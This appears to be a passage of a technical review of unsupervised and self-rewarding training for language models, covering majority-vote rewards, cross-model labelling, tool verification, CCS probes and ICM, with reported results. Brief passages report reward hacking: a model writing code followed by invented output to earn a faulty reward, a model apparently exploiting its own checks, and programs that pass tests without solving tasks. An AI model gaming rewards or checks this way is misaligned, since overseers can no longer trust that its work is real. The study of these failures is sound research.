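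*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates the first two types mathematically. For questions with two possible answers, its upper limit on the trained model's error includes the share of questions whose more probable answer is wrong, whether or not the resulting updates point the same way. The gradient measurements suggest that, for what a model learns about other questions, this share matters less than how closely the errors align.

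A wrong vote also has little immediate effect on its own question when each update includes many questions. Wilson and colleagues estimated how much of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question's own gradient. With 64 to 128 questions per update, the share was 0.09 to 0.38 percent for two Qwen3 models, and with 64 it was 0.83 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With eight questions, it ranged from 3 to 30 percent.

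In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 164 questions with a usable gold signal. To a first approximation, the full vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82 percent of those 76 questions. Nearly all of the push in the right direction came from other questions.

This holds for a single update in which each question appears once. But when He and colleagues trained a model on the same 32 problems hundreds of times, the updates from each problem could accumulate, and the model settled on its wrong answers.

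Some of the improvement also carried over to new problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on votes for other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, or 19.7 percent, compared with only 7.3 percent when new samples were drawn without further training. Three of the 68 majority answers that were right at first became wrong.

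### What right and wrong votes may have in common

Averaging explains why errors do little harm when a useful signal outweighs them, but it does not by itself explain how He and colleagues got an improvement from 32 questions whose votes were almost all wrong.

On questions with a wrong majority, the vote gradients of Qwen3-4B-Base had an average cosine of 0.009 with one another, about as high as the 0.007 for the gold gradients on those questions. Since the errors share almost no direction, what these vote gradients share with one another must be mostly what they also share with gold gradients. Rewarding a popular wrong answer evidently encourages some of the same behaviour as rewarding a right one.

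Part of that behaviour may come from learning the answer format, which both rewards teach. At the first training step, a third of the replies had no answer that the grading program could extract. By step 8 of the run with a gold reward, only 16 percent lacked one. A formatting explanation would fit Zhu and Kang's finding that training only on wrong labels does no better than a reward for format. Wilson and colleagues did not include a format-only reward in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the agreement between vote and gold updates comes from formatting. Formatting is less likely to explain the 13 repaired majorities, because the vote ignores replies without an answer.

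### From one update to a whole run

The training evidence is much narrower than the gradient evidence. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and report results up to step 20. At step 10, even gold updates from different questions agreed poorly, with a cosine of 0.27, and the vote updates were too noisy to compute a corrected cosine. A second run had the same problem, which they could not explain.

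By step 20, Maj@64 on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.845 with the gold reward, but only to 0.772 with the majority-vote reward. Single-sample accuracy rose by 26.2 points with the gold reward and 23.7 with the majority-vote reward. Votes thus produced about nine tenths of the gold reward's gain in single-sample accuracy, but only about a quarter of its gain in majority accuracy. Much of what the model learned from votes was to give more often the answers it already favoured.

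The errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The sum of unrelated errors grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, an exponent of 0.5. Over steps 3 to 11, the measured exponent was 0.594, compared with 0.540 when Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed the direction of each step's error. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). The gold signal grew faster than the errors, with an exponent of 0.762.

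These results are consistent with the collapse that occurs in longer runs. Twenty steps of 256 questions make 5,120 question presentations, compared with 19,200 in the 600-step runs in which He and colleagues saw models collapse. Those longer runs used only 32 questions per step. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the shared signal exceeds question-specific noise at 37 to 66 questions, so unrelated errors would have cancelled less well within each 32-question step.

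Errors accumulated slowly while the useful signal grew faster, so they would not cause collapse if both continued at the same rate. For collapse to occur, either the signal has to weaken or a shared error has to grow. Ding's model describes the second case, in which a slight bias common to many questions reinforces itself. Early on, such a bias could be too weak to distinguish from random error.

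In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show that a shared error can be rare at first and still ruin training. They trained models on arithmetic with a reward that accepted correct answers and also any reply containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving early. When it was "python", the model learned to write code followed by invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero, even though few wrong replies earned the reward at first. Using a correct reward at every second step prevented this collapse, but using one at every tenth step did not. The experiment is only an analogy for self-consistency, because its faulty reward depended on a word rather than on agreement, but a habit of answering 0 could spread in a similar way once it began to win votes.

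The run on votes had some early signs of trouble. The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy on the training questions grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the gold run it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. After step 15, the entropy of the model's output rose sharply, although sharpening should lower it. Measuring gradients throughout a run that collapses could show whether the errors begin to share a direction before accuracy falls.

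## Experiments that demand agreement across wordings, models and outside checks

Drawing more samples from one model with one prompt does not remove the errors those samples share, so several groups have tried other kinds of agreement. Some use more of each reasoning trace, some vary the wording or the model, and some add a program that is separate from the vote. Campbell and Fiske defined validity as agreement between very different methods. If that also holds for training, models rewarded for agreement between more independent sources should learn correct answers more often.

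### Agreement along a reasoning trace

The smallest change keeps the model and the question the same. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang and colleagues introduced CoVo (short for consistency and volatility), which rewards traces whose intermediate steps already point to their final answer.

CoVo cuts each trace into steps. At each point between steps, it calculates the probability the model assigns to each final answer found in its samples for the question. A trace's consistency, $C$, is the share of points at which its own final answer is the most probable. Its volatility, $V$, is the position of the last point at which another answer is more probable, divided by the number of points. Suppose a trace about Henry's ride has four points and ends in 25, but 40 is the most probable answer at the first two and 25 at the last two. Its consistency is 2/4. Positions start at zero, so the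 second point is position 1 and the volatility is 1/4.

All $G$ traces with the same final answer get the same main reward:

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{G} C_i\cos V_i\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{G} C_i\sin V_i\Big)^2}$$

A separate curiosity bonus encourages steps that the model finds improbable.

Because of the division by $G$, an answer gets no extra reward for having more votes. Two samples that answer 25 can each earn more than five that answer 40, so CoVo can promote a minority answer, which a majority-vote reward cannot do. Volatility matters less than the method's name suggests, because the angles run only from 0 to 1 radian. It can lower the reward by at most about 12 percent, and it has no effect if every trace in the group has the same volatility.

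Correct and incorrect traces differed sharply on these measures. On MMLU, average consistency was 0.82 for the correct ones and 0.24 for the incorrect ones. But the analysis concentrates on questions where the samples gave several different answers, which leaves out the most stable errors. A model that always overlooks Henry's second stop may favour 40 from the first step. Its traces would then have a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0, and earn the highest possible main reward.

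After training on unlabelled maths problems, accuracy on MATH-500 in percent was:

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | CoVo | Gold reward (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 78.2 |

CoVo's lead over TTRL is one or two problems out of 500. The gold reward did no better than either method on two of the three models, so this experiment was unlikely to distinguish a good reward from a mediocre one. CoVo's reward tracked correctness more steadily than the majority-vote reward while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was training, and that could matter more in longer runs.

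### Agreement between two wordings

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, varied the wording. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote every training question while keeping its meaning, and the model in training answered each version eight times. Let $\hat{y}$ be the majority answer to the original and $\hat{y}'$ the majority answer to the reworded version. The rewards for a reply $y_i$ to the original and a reply $y'_i$ to the reworded version are

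$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = \hat{y}' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r'_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y'_i = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer to each wording serves as the label for the other. If the original wording of Henry's problem leads to 40 and the new wording to 25, training pushes replies to the original towards 25 and replies to the new wording towards 40. The method doesn't identify the right answer, but a mistake that depends on the wording no longer reinforces itself directly.

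Some of the benefit could come simply from training on more varied questions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues also trained on the union of both wordings with an ordinary majority-vote reward. These are average scores, in percent, over MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024 after training on 7,500 MATH problems:

| Training data and labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, ordinary vote | 58.6 | 38.8 |
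| New wording, ordinary vote | 58.9 | 38.2 |
| Both wordings, ordinary vote | 59.8 | 40.0 |
| Both wordings, exchanged labels | 60.3 | 40.9 |

Adding the second wording produced more than half of the improvement over the original wording. Swapping the labels added another 0.5 points for one model and 0.9 for the other, which is too little to show much about validity.

Exchanging labels had a clearer effect on stability, but only on one dataset. When training used MATH problems, it prevented the collapse that occurred with the majority-vote, self-certainty and low-entropy rewards. Training with exchanged labels also collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 maths problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions may allow more varied rewording.

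A shared error could also explain the collapse. In one printed example, a model trained with the ordinary vote worked out 142 correctly and then answered 0, the same habit that Rahman and colleagues saw. If a model answers 0 to both versions of a question, exchanging the labels changes nothing.

### A slowly changing teacher

A second version of Co-rewarding keeps the original wording and takes its labels from a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the student's:

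$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. The teacher answers each question eight times, and the student gets a reward of 1 for matching the teacher's majority answer.

This version stayed stable on both datasets. The training curves for DAPO-14k cover about 300 steps, or a little under three passes through the problems. Average scores on the same four maths sets, in percent, were:

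| Model | Ordinary vote | Exchanged wordings | Slow teacher | Both methods | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

The teacher did much better than the exchange of wordings, although it is hardly an independent source, since it is a recent version of the same model and reads the same question. It probably did better because it lags behind the student. If the student starts to answer 0 everywhere, the teacher will keep giving mostly its earlier answers for a while, so the student gets little reward for the new habit. If the schedule spans 300 steps, the starting model still accounts for more than a fifth of the teacher's parameters at the end.

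Such a delay can limit errors that arise during training, but it doesn't protect against errors the starting model already makes. The teacher still has to improve along with the student. When Zhang and colleagues never updated it, the average fell to 58.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 36.9 for Llama, still above the ordinary vote.

### Agreement between different models

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, trained two models at once and let each supply the other's labels. If $\hat{y}_B$ is the majority answer among model B's samples, then sample $i$ from model A gets

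$$r_i^A = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i^A = \hat{y}_B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and model B's samples get their rewards from A's majority in the same way. The models share no parameters, and neither contributes to its own label.

A simple mathematical model shows when this should help. Take one question, and combine all wrong answers into a single alternative. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the models' chances of answering correctly, and $M(p)$ the chance that a majority of samples is right. The expected changes are

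$$\frac{dp_A}{dt} = q(p_A)\,\big[2M(p_B)-1\big] \qquad \frac{dp_B}{dt} = q(p_B)\,\big[2M(p_A)-1\big]$$

where $q$ is positive. Model A therefore improves exactly when B's majority is more likely right than wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that both models converge on the right answer if $p_A + p_B > 1$ and on the wrong one if the sum is below 1, provided that they learn at the same rate.

Suppose model A is right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest, while model B has the opposite strengths. Each would end up right on half the questions if trained alone on its own votes, but both would end up right on all of them if trained together, because their probabilities of being right on any question add up to 1.1.

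The same theorem implies that pairing can make a model do worse on some questions. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, A would settle on the right answer alone, but the pair settles on the wrong one. If the two starting probabilities were unrelated and evenly spread between 0 and 1, each model would end up right on half the questions, whether alone or paired. The advantage of pairing depends on the models having different strengths and being right more often than wrong on average.

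The main experiments paired a Qwen model with a Llama model of similar size. Training used the harder MATH problems, with 12 samples per question and two passes through the data. The strongest version, Co-RL+, also gave one of the two models reworded questions. The results are averages, in percent, over seven sets of maths, coding and science questions:

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Slow teacher | Co-RL+ | Gold reward |
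|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ came first in every row, while the slow teacher did worse than TTRL on both of the smaller models. Co-RL+ beat even the gold reward, but that does not mean its labels were better than an answer key, because most of the test questions differ in kind from the training problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, its whole lead over the gold reward comes from GPQA Diamond, where Co-RL+ scored 31.3 percent, compared with 24.2 for the gold reward and about 25 for guessing.

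Yang and colleagues also added the sources of diversity one at a time. By the end of training, the two majority answers matched on 79.8 percent of problems when the models were two copies of the same model, 68.4 percent when they came from different families, and 60.4 percent when one of them also saw reworded questions. Average accuracy rose at each stage, from 47.9 percent with TTRL to 49.8 percent with Co-RL+. Across twelve runs, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over TTRL, with a coefficient of 0.88. However, the runs involve only four models, and disagreement is not useful in itself, since a partner that answered at random would disagree the most.

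The partner can be weaker than the model it helps. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4 percent when paired with the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B, and 58.2 percent with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also started well below the 7B model. When the 3B model supplied labels without learning in return, the 7B model reached only 55.8 percent.

Training two models takes about twice the computation of training one, so Yang and colleagues compared the methods on equal budgets. They trained both models separately with TTRL, then pooled four replies from each in a vote. Pairs trained together beat these pairs by 2.0 to 3.1 points, in tests that included models that answer questions about images. The results for single models are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10 points over TTRL, mostly on GSM8K, where the TTRL version scored 65.7 percent with voting. In the main results, that version scored 77.9 percent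 without voting, so the two figures may come from different checkpoints.

The best evidence on validity is the accuracy of the labels during training. It declined when Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on their own votes, but not when they trained on each other's. By the end of training on each other's votes, both models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than with TTRL. Two passes are still a short test, since He and colleagues' most stable single-model run lasted about four before it collapsed.

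### How often different models make the same mistake

A partner model can correct a mistake only if it does not make the same one. Before any training, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models on 500 MATH problems, with each model answering each problem once. They measured overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models are right and wrong on exactly the same problems, and 0 if they match no more often than chance predicts.

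| Partner for Qwen2.5-7B | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Both give the same wrong answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, with a new sample | 19.0% | 25.4% | 5.2% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.42 |

All five pairs of models from different families had a kappa between 0.31 and 0.42, while all pairs from the same family had one between 0.51 and 0.58. Using different families therefore reduces the overlap but leaves much of it. If their errors were independent, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B would both be wrong on about 18 percent of problems, but they were both wrong on 29 percent.

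Part of this overlap arises only because hard problems are hard for both models. Matching wrong answers are more dangerous for a reward based on agreement. They occurred on 9 of the 500 problems with Llama and on 26 when Qwen2.5-7B was paired with itself. But these counts come from single replies, whereas Co-RL compares a reply with a majority answer, which is more likely to contain a systematic error. Errors would also match more often on multiple-choice questions, which have fewer possible wrong answers.

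The same measurements can be used for a small test of whether more capable models agree more when they are wrong. Kappa was 0.38 for the 3B Qwen and Llama models and 0.42 for the larger pair. But when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 6 percent of the time at both sizes. Two pairs of small models are too few to establish a trend, and the result may not hold outside mathematics. In Hardy and Kim's study of lesson transcripts, 16 models often made errors in the same direction.

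Training can also make a pair of models less independent, because each learns to give the other's majority answers, including the wrong ones. The kappa values are for untrained models, so they may understate how much the models' errors overlap by the end of a run.

### Votes weighted by a tool

An outside check can separate right from wrong answers without relying on another model's opinion. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, kept the vote from TTRL but gave some samples more weight. A language model acting as verifier turns each reply's reasoning into a short Python program, and a Python interpreter runs it. If the output equals the reply's final answer, the reply passes. The label is then

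$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = a], \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \omega & \text{if reply } i \text{ passes} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_i = a]$ is 1 if reply $i$ gives answer $a$ and 0 if it does not. Each sample that matches the label gets a reward of 1. A weight $\omega$ of 5 gave the largest gain for the main model.

Suppose five replies about Henry's ride end in 40, two in 25 and one in 15. If only the two correct replies pass, 25 wins by ten votes to five. If two of the replies ending in 40 also pass, 40 wins by 13 to 10. That could easily happen, because each program is based on the reply's own reasoning. If a reply leaves out the second stop, its program may subtract 20 from 60 and print 40, and running it ensures only that the subtraction is correct, not that the reply interpreted the question correctly.

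Liao and colleagues trained five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on each of three maths sets, for 10 to 80 episodes depending on the set. The weighted vote beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons, and this consistency is more convincing than the size of any single gain. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8 percent with TTRL and 20.8 percent with the weighted vote, a difference of one or two problems out of 30. Gains on MATH-500 ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 points.

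The check was often wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it classified 73.2 percent of replies correctly. It passed 51.5 percent of the correct replies, but only 39.4 percent of the replies it passed were correct. These numbers imply that about 21 percent of all replies were correct, so rejecting every reply would have been right 79 percent of the time. Still, replies that passed were correct more often than replies overall, 39 percent of the time compared with 21 percent.

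If those error rates applied equally to every question, a correct reply would count for 3.1 votes on average and an incorrect one for 1.8. That is enough to reverse a close vote, such as one where the wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the right one 0.35, but it would not usually overcome a wrong answer's lead of five votes to two. Ignoring every reply that failed the check worked less well than weighting, as one would expect with such a noisy check.

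Liao and colleagues also tested whether the verifier had to be a separate model. In two of three cases on AIME 2024, a model that wrote the checking programs for its own replies did almost as well as one with a separate verifier (16.9 against 17.1 percent, and 39.8 against 40.0). In the third case, the separate verifier was clearly better, at 20.8 percent against 16.7. All of these scores were higher than TTRL's. Running the program therefore seems to matter at least as much as which model writes it. But accuracy fell below TTRL's when the model could call the tool while answering and the vote used the results.

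The largest gain came from logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, A says that B is a knave, and B says that the two are of different kinds. The only solution is that A is a knave and B is a knight. The verifier translated the model's solutions into formal constraints, which the Z3 solver checked. Accuracy rose from 52.1 to 78.5 percent, whereas TTRL lowered it to 48.6 percent. A solver can check a puzzle like this completely if the translation is correct.

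### A model that checks its own answers

He and colleagues had models check their own answers, without a second model or an outside program. They used Countdown, a task in which the model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and reaches a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 45, one solution is (7 + 8) × 3. A solution may take several attempts to find, but checking it takes one short calculation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such problems. The model wrote an expression and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether the expression used the right numbers and reached the target.

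The paper first describes a ground-truth scoring function for computing the reward, but later describes the model's own verdict as the reward used during training. Only the second description fits the results, because the reward sometimes disagreed with the true score, which could not have happened if the scoring function had supplied the reward. The scoring function apparently measured the verdicts' accuracy and provided the gold reward for a comparison run.

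Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, and He and colleagues think the model had begun to exploit its own checks. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, and the share of correct expressions rose throughout. Both models did better than with a reward based on the probability of the whole reply. The experiment did not include a majority-vote reward, so it doesn't show whether checking beats voting on this task.

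Self-checking also depended on the wording of the checking prompt. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both. That version improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

This check would usually be ranked among the least independent, since the same parameters produce the answer and the verdict. It may work because checking is a different and much easier task than finding the answer. A model that fails to find an expression for 45 can still multiply 15 by 3. But checking an answer to Henry's problem means reading the question again, so a model that overlooked the second stop the first time could easily overlook it again.

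### Incomplete checks

He and colleagues argue that outside checks are a better way to scale up training, because a program that runs code or validates proofs stays equally reliable however sophisticated the model's output becomes. The checking procedure does stay reliable, but whether it is a better way to scale training also depends on what it covers. The faulty leap-year programs in the earlier example would pass any set of tests that leaves out years such as 1900. A more capable model may also be better at finding programs that pass the tests without solving the task.

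Proof checkers avoid the problem of untested cases because they verify that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. But a person or model first has to translate the question into a formal statement. If the formal version of Henry's problem leaves out the second stop, the checker will accept a proof that the answer is 40.

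## Training on logical coherence between different statements

A model that overlooks Henry's second stop may answer 40 every time it is asked for the distance between the stops. But when asked directly where the second stop is, the same model might correctly say mile 45, which implies a distance of 25 miles. Comparing answers to different questions can therefore expose a mistake that repeating one question cannot. Several methods search for logically consistent answers, often starting from the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

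### A probe that obeys the rule for negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) applied this rule to a model's internal activations instead of its replies. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS creates one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". The model reads both, and CCS records its activations at the last token. To remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and treats the "No" texts in the same way. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

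$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for answers read from the models' output probabilities and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's output fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations evidently contained correct information that the output did not reflect.

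However, swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ does not change the loss, so the loss cannot determine which answers are true. Burns and colleagues tried both ways of assigning true and false to the answers on each test set and reported the higher accuracy.

### Other features that satisfy the rule

One can also exchange the two probabilities on some questions and not on others. The total loss stays the same, but the answers change. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a general result of this kind. Let $h$ be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a loss of

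$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

which is the lowest possible. A probe that knew every answer could do no better.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to compute most of these features, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave the model Chinchilla-70B movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. They then trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

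They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They note that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes predicted Alice's wrong answers for companies but classified other topics accurately.

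The rule for negation may also contribute little to CCS's successes. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use the rule and only finds the direction in which the activations vary most, yet PCA and CCS agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. CCS's successes may come mostly from contrasting the "Yes" and "No" texts.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more logical rules would exclude random words but not other people's beliefs. Representing what different political groups or cultures believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

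One response was to remove distractors before the search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS removes only the most prominent difference, the one between "Yes" and "No", and that the next most prominent need not be knowledge. The method sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. If the "Banana" texts form a cluster, subtracting the cluster's average removes what they have in common. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried the method on some of their harder datasets, but it did not meaningfully change their conclusion that no method was reliable.

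### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to the critique of CCS by adding a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), marks a set of statements as true or false so that the labels obey simple logical rules and the model can predict each label from all the others. They call the second property mutual predictability. For labels $y_i$ on statements $x_i$ in a dataset $D$, the score is

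$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled statements}) - I(D)$$

where $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that break a rule and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate each probability, ICM puts the other labelled statements in the prompt as examples.

The statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" can each be paired with their reverse. If exactly one statement in each pair must be true, there are four possible labellings. The labelling that favours both honesty and correct code will be the most predictable to a model that has learned what "harmless" means, so it should get the highest score.

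If predictability is the only objective, giving every statement the same label is a trivial solution. Without the logical rules, this happened almost every time on one dataset but rarely on another.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. It picks another statement and gives it the label that the model finds most probable, given the current labels.
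3. If the new label breaks a rule, it compares the consistent ways to label the two conflicting statements and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely for larger drops and later in the search.

Step 2 can pick a statement that already has a label, which gives the search a chance to correct early mistakes. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels, or used them as examples in the prompt. Test accuracy, in percent, was:

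| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (trusted) |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (trusted) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person each) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7 | 80.5 (trusted) |

On Alpaca, the training labels came from single annotators, while each test label was the majority vote of four. ICM therefore did better than noisy individual judgements, but not necessarily than careful ones. On the blog task, five human annotators never contradicted themselves, so their labels passed the consistency check that ICM uses, but only about 60 percent of those labels were correct.

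Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These worked less well, perhaps because ICM's labels fit how the model represents the task. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for survey questions whose answers differ between countries. With 20 or 30 examples in the prompt, ICM's labels led to higher accuracy than the correct labels did, even though only 75 percent of ICM's labels were correct for Brazil and 83.5 percent for Britain. Coherent labels may be easier to learn from when there are few examples, so a model's success after training does not prove that the labels were correct.

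In their largest test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning. They then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, though the ICM version was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants, so the result is only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

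ICM fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems, counted whichever one mentioned the sun as "better", and prompted the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It may have found a coherent standard for good poetry other than mentioning the sun.

### How much of the gain comes from coherence

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) reports that much simpler methods achieve most of what ICM does. It compares the model's performance when given no examples with its performance when given many correctly labelled ones, and measures how much of that gap each method closes. A few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap, presumably because even mislabelled examples show the model what the task is. A method that reused the model's own predictions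 as examples and enforced the logical rules closed 83 to 100 percent. This method did not calculate mutual predictability, although reusing predictions may increase it indirectly.

The gains also depended on small training sets. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points. The methods without labels mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50 to 55 percent accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size, but they suggest that methods without labels generally fall behind because large training runs teach a model new things, while these methods only bring out what it already knows.

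They also had trouble reproducing ICM's results. They used the published code and settings that the original group confirmed, but the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled 256 examples. A user without correct labels to measure accuracy against would not have known when to stop the search.

A separate problem is that ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA was based on the correct labels. It forced answers with the same correct label to share a predicted label. For example, one question asks for the largest city in Europe that does not host its national government. The answer key marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as wrong, so a model that rejects London is led to reject the other three. ICM's 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA may therefore be too high. Wen and colleagues reran ICM on a copy of the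 data without labels to guard against leaks, but a rule derived from the labels could still reveal them.

Canavan and colleagues then tested methods of this kind under less favourable conditions. They used CCS, PCA and, in place of ICM, the reuse of predictions, which produces labels of similar accuracy with less compute.

In one test, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The harm seemed to depend on how prominent the distractor was to the model.

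In another test, the methods were used to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Almost all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the data mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, the methods were roughly as confident in the value judgements as in the maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in the cases these methods are meant for, because there would be no trusted answers to compare with.

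### Two coherent labellings of three claims

Three claims about Henry's ride show why coherence does not identify the truth: the ride was 60 miles long, the first stop was at mile 20, and the second was 15 miles before the end.

| Claim | True labelling | False labelling |
|---|---|---|
| A. The second stop was at mile 45 | True | False |
| B. Henry rode 25 miles between his stops | True | False |
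| C. Henry did not ride 25 miles between his stops | False | True |

Because the first stop was at mile 20, A and B must have the same label. B and C must have opposite labels. Of the eight ways to label the claims, only the two in the table satisfy both rules.

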